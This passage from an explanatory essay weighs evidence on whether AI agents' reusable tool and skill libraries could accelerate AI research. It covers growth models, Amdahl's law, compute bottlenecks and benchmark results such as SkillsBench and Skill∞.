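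That calculation leaves out what tools do for the rest of A. A script that catches faulty training data can lead to a better model, which then writes better scripts. The software around a model can also be worth a great deal. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single new technique for prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, though only in particular areas. ("Compute" is the usual word for computing power or the amount of computation.)

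There is also a limit to how much any one tool can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that runs a mathematical operation on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. Similarly, a version of `fixdates` that converts every date correctly cannot become any more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to improve, and progress then slows until AI can help with something else. A library can keep growing past these limits only if agents keep finding new jobs for tools.

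### Combining tools

Existing tools can be combined to do new jobs. In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. A repository with 200 scripts has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Doubling the number of scripts roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the groups of three by about eight.

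This is a good reason to think that agents won't run out of things to try, and it supports the premise that a larger stock makes new items easier to produce. In the rainfall example, the second agent could match rainfall to river levels only because it already had a script that put the dates in order.

But most combinations are useless, and finding the useful ones requires testing. If each test takes five minutes, one machine would take about 69 days to test all 19,900 pairs and more than twelve years to test every group of three. Weitzman concluded that once possible combinations become abundant, growth depends on how much effort a society can put into developing them. In the growth model, that effort is part of R, so recombination doesn't remove the need for r to be above 1.

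Agents could spend less time testing combinations of tools by running tests in parallel and by skipping combinations they judge unlikely to work. Running tests in parallel helps most when each test is quick and reliable, as it is for a date converter. How much time skipping saves depends on whether the agents' judgement improves as the library grows, which isn't guaranteed.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the total speedup is

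1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and tools speed up 80 days of that work tenfold. Those 80 days become 8, so with the other 20 the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the tools made their part of the work instant, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up that part alone can't make the project more than 5 times as fast.

| Share of work that tools speed up | Total speedup if that part is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
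|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once tools have made their part of the work fast, making them even faster achieves little compared with extending them to more of the work. This is a serious problem for a library that keeps improving at the same jobs, because the remaining 20 days might be spent waiting for experiments or deciding what to study.

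Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs every task in fixed proportions. Researchers can sometimes do more of the tasks that have become faster and less of the others, for example by running many quick checks in place of one expert review. Tadepalli's model allows for this with a parameter σ (sigma), which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If AI can do 80% of tasks, the maximum speedup at σ = 0 is a factor of 5, the same as under Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's main estimate, σ = 0.61, the maximum works out to a factor of about 62, though reaching it would take unlimited compute.

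The share of work that AI can do is also rising. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for an AI system to complete it with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If AI could already do 80% of the work, one doubling would bring its share to 92% and raise Amdahl's limit from 5 to 12.5. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder, but some short decisions, such as which project to abandon, may be harder for AI than their length suggests.

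In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to get cheaper at the tasks it already does. Cost was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result is mildly encouraging for reusable tools, because a script that spares agents from solving a problem again lowers the cost of work they can already do.

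### Improvement spread over many tools and people

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, describes recursive improvement as a process in which many specialised tools each make research somewhat easier, while people connect the tools and choose what to do with them. He thinks the familiar picture of one program improving itself gets the mechanism wrong.

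Drexler's main example is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, software must calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers used to work out the formulas for this by hand for every new type of network, and they often made mistakes. Theano and later software libraries automated the calculation, which let many more people try new designs. Some of the systems they built now help write research software. None of these programs rewrote itself. Drexler argues that a collection of tools can be general even if no single tool in it is.

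He expects reusable tools to help most where many projects share a bottleneck, such as coding, preparing data, tracking experiments or managing computers. He thinks that removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but that removing all of them would bring a revolution. This fits Amdahl's law, because the work that tools haven't sped up comes to take most of a project's time.

Drexler convincingly describes how tools help to produce tools, but does not estimate how fast the process runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if recursive self-improvement just means a technology contributing to its own improvement, nearly every technology in human history qualifies. Blacksmiths used hammers to make better hammers for thousands of years without explosive progress. Whether AI tools are different depends on how much of the research they can do and how quickly ideas get harder to find,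 which is the same question about r.

### Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor.

Most of his evidence concerns how fast AI has improved at the parts of AI research. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to get the code from a published paper running and reproduce its results, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic uses a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small models to perform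 well on benchmarks. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by professional researchers.

Clark then argues that AI research consists mostly of what he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. Researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came from a rare new idea, but such ideas account for little of the daily work. He thought at the time that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but he expected automation to go ahead without them, though more slowly. He noted that every benchmark has flaws and relied on the overall trend instead of any one score.

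This is good evidence that agents can do much of the work in R. It is weaker evidence about reuse, because most of these benchmarks test agents on separate tasks rather than on whether they build on earlier agents' work. Clark's forecast is also about automation rather than acceleration. AI systems could build their successors without human help even if each one took longer to build than the last.

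Forecasters who answered a question about acceleration itself gave lower numbers. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The question was whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% in the first group and 8% among the superforecasters. When the forecasters imagined AI outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The survey is weak evidence about who is right, because the sample was very small and it predates most of Clark's evidence. But it shows that people can expect capable AI researchers and still doubt that progress would triple in speed.

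### Compute and experiments

Many people who doubt that software progress can accelerate by itself expect limited computing power to hold it back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing new training methods takes a great many chips. Adding a million AI agents would not increase the number of chips available.

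The growth model can include this by making research input depend on both labour, with an exponent of α (alpha), and experimental compute, with an exponent of 1 − α. If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows with A, r becomes λα/β. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill take compute's share to be about two-thirds. α is then about one-third, which divides r by about three and puts it below 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 already allows for limited compute, so the disagreement is over how large that allowance should be.

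The effect could be even stronger if extra labour can't make up for missing experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. When they measured total compute, labour and compute were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. (Values above 1 mean that one can largely replace the other.) When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its best models, the elasticity was about zero, so more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

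These results point in opposite directions, and neither is solid. The study had only 27 observations, and for lack of better data Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The study does establish that the conclusion depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. Under the second, progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

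Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Agents could also plan experiments better, find bugs before starting, stop unpromising runs early and extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Whether efficiency gains let a company run more useful experiments depends on how large the experiments have to be. If the company needs to test ideas on models close to its largest, and it uses each gain to make its largest model more powerful, the number of such tests doesn't rise. Extrapolating from smaller models would avoid this problem, but some improvements are valuable only at large scale. One study that Tadepalli cites accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and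 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If similar future gains also need ever larger models, software progress will slow when compute stops growing.

The objection is weaker for reusable tools than for new training methods. An agent can test a date converter in seconds on an ordinary computer, and Eth and Davidson expect r to be higher if improvements to prompts and scaffolding can produce large gains. Testing can still take a lot of resources, though. Weco's researchers had the resources for only three runs of each agent in their ignition test, even though they were changing software rather than weights.

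A related objection is that training a new model can take months, which sets a minimum time for each generation. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Shared tools avoid the delay because an agent can use a new script minutes after another agent saves it, although the underlying model is no better than before.

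### Research judgement

Other sceptics expect progress to be limited by research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort. The growth model leaves this out because it treats research input as a single quantity. Tadepalli argues that if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of them could, then running twice as many agents on the same computers doesn't necessarily double R.

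Clark answers that most progress hasn't needed exceptional judgement. There is also some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research made by AI models and human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing between options within a project is easier to test than choosing which project to pursue, so the comparison may miss the decisions that matter most.

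A shared store can help with judgement as well as routine work if agents save records of what failed. The hyperagents did this on a small scale by keeping notes on earlier versions. Such notes are most useful when the next problem resembles the last one. Agents have to rely more on the model's own judgement when they face a new kind of problem.

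## How agents make a tool and keep it for later tasks

A growing stock of tools can speed up work only if agents turn the solution to one task into a tool that works on others. Researchers have wanted to automate this for decades. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO wrote and tested its own problem-solving rules, but it depended heavily on its user to throw out the bad ones, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

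Two systems from May 2023 showed how language models could do more of the work of making and reusing tools. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a small program for each thing its Minecraft player learned to do, such as making a stone shovel, and kept the programs that worked. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had an expensive model write each tool once for a cheaper model to use many times. Most later designs follow roughly the same procedure.

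### From a solved task to a stored tool

Systems differ in what prompts them to make a tool. In Cai and colleagues' design, a small model called the dispatcher compares each request with the descriptions of existing tools. If none fits, a strong model or a person handles the request, and the system saves it until there are enough similar requests to make a tool from. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a single failed search of the library prompts the agent to make a tool. In Voyager, GPT-4 keeps proposing new tasks that suit what the player already owns and can do, so the system doesn't wait for requests.

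The agent then has to generalise its solution. Code written for one task usually contains values specific to that task, such as a file path or a date. The agent replaces these with parameters, which a later caller fills in. Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 to make each function "generic and reusable" because later functions would build on it. Cai and colleagues gave the model three solved problems and asked for one function that could handle them all. On the three hardest kinds of task, GPT-4 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all 15, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

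The agent then tests the tool, preferably on other examples. Cai and colleagues used three more solved problems as tests, but the error messages helped the model correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. The tests were more useful as examples of how to turn a question into a function call, so the system stored them with the tool. Voyager had no answer key, so a second copy of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game whether the program had completed its task. Without this check, the player found 73% fewer kinds of item. The checker sometimes made mistakes, such as not recognising that a player holding spider string had beaten a spider.

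Finally, the agent stores the tool with a description that later agents can search. Voyager converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, it writes a rough plan, converts the plan into an embedding too, and shows GPT-4 the five programs whose descriptions are closest. Cai and colleagues' dispatcher read the descriptions directly and picked the right tool 95% of the time, though it only had to distinguish six kinds of task.

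The whole procedure, including upkeep of the library, looks roughly like this:

```
solve(task):
    tool = library.search(task)          # compares descriptions
    if a tool fits:
        answer = run tool with the values in this task
        if answer passes the check: return answer
        draft = repaired copy of the tool
    else:
        draft = new code for this task
    revise draft until its answer passes, or give up

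    new_tool = draft with fixed values turned into parameters
    if new_tool passes tests on other examples:
        library.save(new_tool, description, sample calls)
    return the answer from draft

every so often:
    merge tools that do the same job, and test the result
    retire tools that fail or that no task uses
```

### An example: finding a time to meet

In one of Cai and colleagues' problems, two people want to meet for an hour. A is free at 12:00–12:30, 13:00–13:30, 14:30–15:30 and 17:30–18:00, and B has five free periods. GPT-4 wrote a reusable function, `find_earliest_time_slot`, rather than just comparing the two lists and answering that no time works. The function takes A's free periods, B's free periods and the length of the meeting in minutes. For each pair of periods, it takes the later start and the earlier end. If the time between them is long enough, it returns the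 later start. The longest overlap here is 30 minutes, so the function finds no slot.

Suppose that two other people later need 45 minutes. The cheaper model doesn't have to compare any times. It only copies the new values into a call:

```
find_earliest_time_slot(
    [("09:00", "10:30"), ("14:00", "16:00")],
    [("10:00", "11:00"), ("15:00", "17:00")],
    45)
```

The morning overlap lasts only 30 minutes, but both people are free from 15:00 to 16:00, so the function returns 15:00.

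GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 18.9% of 240 problems of this kind by itself and 100% with the function. GPT-4 solved 55.6% by itself, and each call to it cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If making the tool took ten GPT-4 calls, for instance, the savings from using it with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of calling GPT-4 would cover that cost by the eleventh use.

The function also has limits that could easily go unnoticed in testing. It can't handle three people. It returns the earliest slot only if the free periods are listed in order of time, and tests that always list them that way would never reveal the problem. Another of GPT-4's functions, which solves puzzles about the order of objects on a shelf, tries every possible order, which means 120 orders for five objects but about 3.6 million for ten. A later agent that trusts the description may not learn of such limits until the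 tool fails.

### What an agent can store

Functions are only one of the things agents keep:

| Stored item | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Exact steps that run the same way each time | The reasons for the steps, and the ability to handle cases its parameters don't cover |
| Written procedure | The order of work, with reasons and warnings | Precision, because a model has to interpret the text each time |
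| Sub-agent | A whole way of doing a job, including the points where a model makes a decision | Predictability, and some of the savings, because it may call a model on every run |
| Record of past actions | What happened, including failures and details that a summary would omit | Brevity, because a later agent has to work out which parts matter |

Code has a clear advantage over written reasoning for problems with exact answers. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a function or reasoning that GPT-4 had written out. It solved 79.7% of the ordering puzzles with the function and 36.8% with the reasoning.

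Text is better for storing advice that can't be turned into a calculation. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes a robot-designing agent that stores written rules about what to avoid as well as what to try, because lessons from failures often carry over to new designs as reliably as lessons from successes. The agent also tracks how much evidence supports each rule.

*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores whole sub-agents. Each is a Python program that can use tools and call a language model, and each has a SKILL.md file. In one demonstration, Claude Code, a different agent system, read these files and used two saved sub-agents, one to transcribe a spoken request for a spreadsheet and the other to create it.

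To measure the savings, Zhang and colleagues gave agents two batches of 15 tasks and counted the tokens (word fragments) that the coordinating agent wrote. On the second batch, the averages per task were:

| What the agent saved from the first batch | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,022 | 7,029 |
| Written lessons | 6,210 | 8,223 |
| Sub-agents | 2,971 | 3,862 |

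These counts leave out the tokens that sub-agents used, so some of the work may have moved to them instead of disappearing. In the first batch, when AgentFactory's library started out empty, its count with Opus was already about half that of the agent that saved nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reuse within the batch, but handing work to new sub-agents would also lower the count. The change between batches is better evidence of reuse, because AgentFactory's count fell by 31% with Opus and 58% with Sonnet, while the count for the agent that saved nothing fell by 15% with Opus and rose by 2% with Sonnet.

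A system can also keep several kinds of item together. *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research assistant for chemistry and materials science that saves a solution when the user is satisfied with it. A model condenses the solution into short notes and a map of related materials and software, which the system stores with the full original. For a new request, the system searches this memory and tries to adapt an old solution if the task looks manageable. If the code fails, a slower group of agents searches the web, writes a new solution and debugs it.

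In CASCADE's main test, these slower agents, using GPT-5, succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at 116 kinds of research task, compared with 35.4% for a version that couldn't search or debug. The test didn't measure reuse, because Huang and colleagues turned the memory off. Their evidence of reuse is a single demonstration involving battery voltages. A scientist told the system to obtain one crystal structure by removing lithium from another, rather than fetching it from a database. The system saved this correction along with its own code. In a later conversation, it retrieved the experience and repeated the calculation with four different models.

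### Whether a library helps its owner

Voyager gives an early indication that a library helps an agent with new tasks. Wang and colleagues placed the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts, averaging 26 to 36 rounds. They also gave the library to another agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes to 4 in 12 attempts.

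The advantage depended on how far a task built on earlier ones. In a separate test, the player made its first wooden and stone tools about as quickly without the library as with it. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that stored programs matter most when agents can combine them.

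### Merging, repairing and pruning

Libraries deteriorate without upkeep. Li describes an experiment with AutoRefine, a system tested on trip planning. When researchers switched off its regular merging and pruning, the library grew 4.5-fold and its utilization fell from 0.71 to 0.08. The share of plans that passed fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Upkeep isn't worthwhile for an agent with only a few tasks, because the agent finishes before the benefits make up for the extra work.

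Agents often merge similar tools by adding a parameter. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum chemistry, had separate tools for molecules in a gas and in a solvent. It combined each pair into one tool with the solvent as an option, and after a further merger it had 15 tools instead of 18. It kept the old versions until a separate agent had checked the new ones. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) goes further and tests each merged tool on past examples that used the originals.

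That extra test is important because tools with similar descriptions can behave differently. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) merges skills if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Two versions of `fixdates`, one for files that put the day first and one for files that put the month first, could easily pass that threshold, and merging them carelessly would bring back the April–March mistake.

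Agents usually start repairing a stored tool when they use it on a task slightly different from the one it was made for. For example, one AgentFactory sub-agent wrote README files for software projects. Its first version worked for only one project. The second asked a language model to find the project's location in the request, but used a fixed location if that failed. The third found the location by matching a text pattern, which was more reliable.

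Deciding what to delete is harder. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* removes any skill that goes unused for five rounds in a row. This keeps the library small, but a company using the same rule would lose its tool for annual accounts before the next year's accounts were due. *Selm* (2026) accepts a change to the library only if scores on validation tasks improve, and it moves weak skills to a "graveyard" so that agents don't keep adding them back under the same name. *SkillOps* (2026) finds and repairs faults using fixed rules, which avoids the expense of calling a model.

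### A shared library of robot code

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, applied this approach to a much larger body of code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the software for a simulated two-armed robot, including a library that its tasks share. Once the robot starts a task, it runs only this code, without an AI model. The robot succeeded in 70.24% of attempts on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, compared with 31.38% for the next best system. The code relied on object shapes and camera settings that the benchmark publishes, which somebody would have to measure for a real robot.

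Each task has a program that sets the order of steps and calls shared code for seeing, moving and gripping. When agents write a program for a new task, they can combine existing functions, or copy the sequence of steps from an old task and replace one decision. They can also add an option to a shared function and leave it off by default. One task required the robot to lift objects diagonally near the wall of a basket, so the agents added that option, and every other task kept lifting straight up. Old tasks whose own code hadn't changed succeeded 78.4% of the time before the agents began adding new tasks and 79.9% afterwards, so the additions did no large harm.

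This process is only Level 2 in the classification from *Vision in the Era of Agents*, because people designed the loop in which the agents worked and the library didn't change the agents that wrote it. Hu and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement. They also predict that abilities will grow exponentially as the library improves, but their graph of this growth isn't based on measurements.

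The library supplies 83% of the lines of code that new tasks run. Shared lines are counted again for every task that runs them, so this figure is much higher than the shared portion of all the code the agents wrote. The layers that all tasks use contain about 14,000 lines. Code for particular families of objects adds another 28,500, and programs for individual tasks add 23,500, more than a third of the total.

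A line count also doesn't measure how much difficulty the library removed. A ten-line charting script may run thousands of lines of someone else's plotting code, and the hard part may still be choosing what to plot. For the robot, the remaining 17% contains the decisions specific to each task. The shared code also caused some problems, such as when a fixed size limit made the robot overlook a small watch.

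The figure also does not measure success. On the final test, the robot succeeded in 56.7% of attempts at making toast, 32.0% at hanging mugs, 28.0% at sweeping blocks and 24.0% at filling a pen holder. Its average on these four new tasks was about 35%, half its rate on the whole benchmark. The agents never produced a working program for another task, putting tools in a toolbox.

*LAGO* (2026), which describes another agent with a growing library, reports a similar figure. The agent took 78.8% to 86.4% of its procedures for carrying out tasks from the library instead of creating new ones. *LAGO* notes that this measures how much the agent retrieved, not how much the retrieved content helped. Agents writing new programs with the robot library reached their first success on each of the four tasks in 4.0 to 6.4 hours, but Hu and colleagues report no comparable times for the same agents starting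 without the library.

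## Whether agents do better with skills written by agents

To find out whether stored material helps, researchers have to compare the same agent's performance on the same tasks with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for skills that people had selected and for skills that agents wrote for themselves.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench tests agents on tasks from fields such as finance, health care, manufacturing and software engineering. An agent works on each task in a container, an isolated copy of an operating system, and a test script then checks whether the result passes. In the February 2026 version, agents attempted 84 tasks under three conditions: with no skills, with a folder of human-curated skills, and when asked to write down useful procedures of their own before starting.

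Curated skills raised the average pass rate of seven systems from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering, which models' training already covers well, to 51.9 points in health care. Five of the systems also wrote their own skills, which lowered their pass rates by 1.3 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points this way, GPT-5.2 lost 5.6, and the other three stayed level or got slightly worse. Many of the self-written skills were vague. For example, one recommended a common Python library for processing data without specifying which functions to call.

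Good curated skills often contain specialist knowledge that a model doesn't apply on its own. In one task, the agent has to find the measuring stations on American rivers where a flood occurred. Agents without skills tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The curated skill names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explains how to calculate it. In a later version of the benchmark, which covered 18 systems, the average pass rate on this task was 1.9% without the skill and 68.5% with it.

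Two choices favoured the curated skills. Reviewers rejected tasks that weren't significantly easier with skills, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of those they had scored for quality. The 16.2 points therefore measure what a good skill can add where an agent needs one, and most published skills are worse. The curated skills also weren't necessarily written by people. Reviewers ran AI-detection software on the task instructions, but they checked the skills for accuracy and general usefulness. The comparison is therefore closer to one between checked and unchecked skills than one between human-written and AI-written skills.

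The later version has 87 tasks and a different procedure for self-generated skills, which Li and colleagues tried on three newer systems. Each system combines a model with its own company's harness:

| System | No skills | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2 points) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
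| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Better models benefited from good skills at least as much as the earlier ones had, but they lost more from their own.

### Why writing a skill first can do harm

In the later version, one session writes the skill and another uses it. The writer can look at the task and its files but is told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempts the task with the skill available but without access to the writer's reasoning.

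The agent writing the skill therefore has to guess which parts of a task will be difficult, and the second agent can't tell that it guessed. In one task, agents had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The writer stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. In both trials the second agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task warns against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept answers that treat the coordinates as millimetres, so the case is better evidence of how an assumption spreads than of how often agents are wrong.

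Writing a skill can also take time away from the task. With Claude Code, both sessions shared a single trial. In one trial, the writer correctly exported a 3D model to a temporary folder but, as instructed, didn't submit the file. The trial ended while it was still writing the skill. Claude Code passed the same task with curated skills and with no skills.

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI that they had picked for their extreme results, so the runs may not be typical. In 10 of them, the second agent never opened or mentioned the self-generated skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but an unread skill shouldn't make an agent do worse than it would with no skill. Trials that produced no score could account for at most about 1 point of Codex's loss and 3 points of Gemini CLI's. Most of the loss on these two systems remains unexplained.

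The clearest success is weak evidence for the value of self-written skills. On a task about fixing an unstable web page, the agent that wrote the skill listed the exact components at fault and every page element that the tests check. The second agent passed with these answers, but the skill would be of little use on any other page.

A later experiment found much smaller effects from writing skills in advance. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model passed 45.5% of trials without skills, 42.9% when it wrote its own first, and 48.0% when it wrote them with Anthropic's skill-creator, the guide that the writers in SkillsBench also used. Together with the 1.3-point loss in the February version, this suggests that writing a skill before trying the task does little on average. The larger losses were probably due partly to how those trials were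 run.

### Skills that agents improve through practice

Skill∞'s own agents instead learn from attempts. A "meta agent" follows a meta-skill, a skill for improving other skills. It starts with a nearly empty skill, watches an agent use it on training tasks, and works out from the record why the agent failed. It then writes one or two revised versions and scores them on separate validation tasks. A reviewer that hasn't seen the meta agent's reasoning rejects any version that is unusable or that the agent never opens. The meta agent can try up to four versions of each skill. It runs on the same model as the agent it helps, so the skills don't come from a stronger model.

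With GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness, Tao and colleagues obtained these pass rates on the 83 test tasks, with five trials of each:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Agent, written before the task | 42.9% |
| Agent, using skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, a fixed procedure with two rounds of revision | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
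| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

All three methods that revise skills after trying them did clearly better than the two that write them once. They give the skill writer information that the writers in SkillsBench lacked. In Skill∞, the meta agent can read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions as well as the records of failed attempts, and it gets a validation score for each revision.

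One task involved exporting the parts of a 3D scene to separate files. With the starting skill, the agent failed all five test trials. A training run had exported 60 individual parts correctly but put some of the combined parts in the wrong position. The meta agent traced this to how the scene's coordinates were converted. It added an export script, wrote down the rules for assigning and positioning parts, and rewrote the skill's description so later agents would know when to open it. The agent then passed all five trials.

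This access to tests also makes the comparison with human-curated skills uneven. The finished skill for the 3D task names an input file and an output folder, details of a kind that SkillsBench's rules prohibit in curated skills. Tao and colleagues don't say how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks. If they are nearly identical, some of the optimised skills may be closer to answer keys than to general procedures. The result is still useful to a company whose agents repeat the same kinds of job, but it isn't good evidence that agents know more than people about how to do the work.

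The two kinds of skill also seem to contain different knowledge. On tasks that the agent never passed alone but passed at least 40% of the time with curated skills, it averaged 58.5% with curated skills and 29.2% with skills from Skill∞. On 19 other tasks that it never passed alone or with curated skills, it passed 30.5% of the time with skills from Skill∞. These gaps are somewhat exaggerated, because Tao and colleagues used the same trials to group the tasks and to measure the gaps.

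Letting the meta agent try more versions of a skill raised the pass rate further. On tasks where the usual four versions had already brought large gains, the pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% when the meta agent could try one version, and 82.5% when it could try eight. Optimising each skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them from text the model had already processed.

### What the ablation adds

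The meta agent can also revise the meta-skill after observing how well it works on several skill-improvement jobs. Tao and colleagues found a pass rate of 60.7% with the revised meta-skill and 55.9% with the original. This is evidence that the improver got better, because the comparison is a form of the recursion test described earlier, in which researchers give the old and new improvers the same job.

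The evidence is fairly thin, though. The difference is 20 more passes in 415 trials, and the improved meta-skill came from a single run of self-improvement. It raised scores in four of the eight fields, left one unchanged, and lowered them in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems by only one to three trials each.

The change in behaviour is easier to see. The original meta-skill often accepted revisions that only tied with the previous version. While improving itself, the meta agent found that this had let the same fault through twice in a row, so it added a rule that a tied revision must show progress on the failure it was meant to fix. Across the 83 tasks, the share of tied revisions it accepted fell from 83% to 54%.

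Most of Skill∞'s benefit came from the original meta-skill, which let agents test and revise their skills and raised the pass rate by 10.4 points over having no skill. Improving the way agents revised their skills added another 4.8 points.

### How often experience leads to a useful skill

Skill∞ tests each revision before choosing one. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without that testing in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They had agents attempt training tasks, used a model to condense the records of those attempts into a skill, and tried the skill on new tasks. They put the skill's text directly into the agents' instructions, so the agents always read it.

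Six models used the skills and five of them also wrote skills, which gave 30 pairings in each of five fields. Averaging the gains and counting the losses in their results gives:

| Field | Average change | Pairings in which the skill did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | +0.5 points | 14 of 30 |
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 4 of 30 |
| Software engineering | +2.1 | 4 of 30 |
| Web search | +2.3 | 10 of 30 |
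| Calling software tools | +2.9 | 5 of 30 |

In 25 of the 150 pairings, a model used a skill it had written from its own experience. Its performance improved in 19 of these, got worse in 5 and stayed the same in 1, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. Such skills help more often than not, but an agent that keeps every skill it writes will keep quite a few that make it worse.

Being good at a task didn't make a model good at writing skills for it. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 scored highest on spreadsheets without skills, but the skills it wrote helped least. The skills written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, helped most.

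### Moving skills from one model to another

A shared repository is most valuable if a skill helps models other than the one that wrote it. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same two spreadsheet skills. One was based on attempts by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six on these tasks, and the other on attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest. The same model condensed both sets of attempts into skills. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised every model's score, by between 1.8 and 9.5 points. The one based on Qwen's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. A company that moves to a stronger model may therefore lose performance if it keeps skills based on an older model's attempts.

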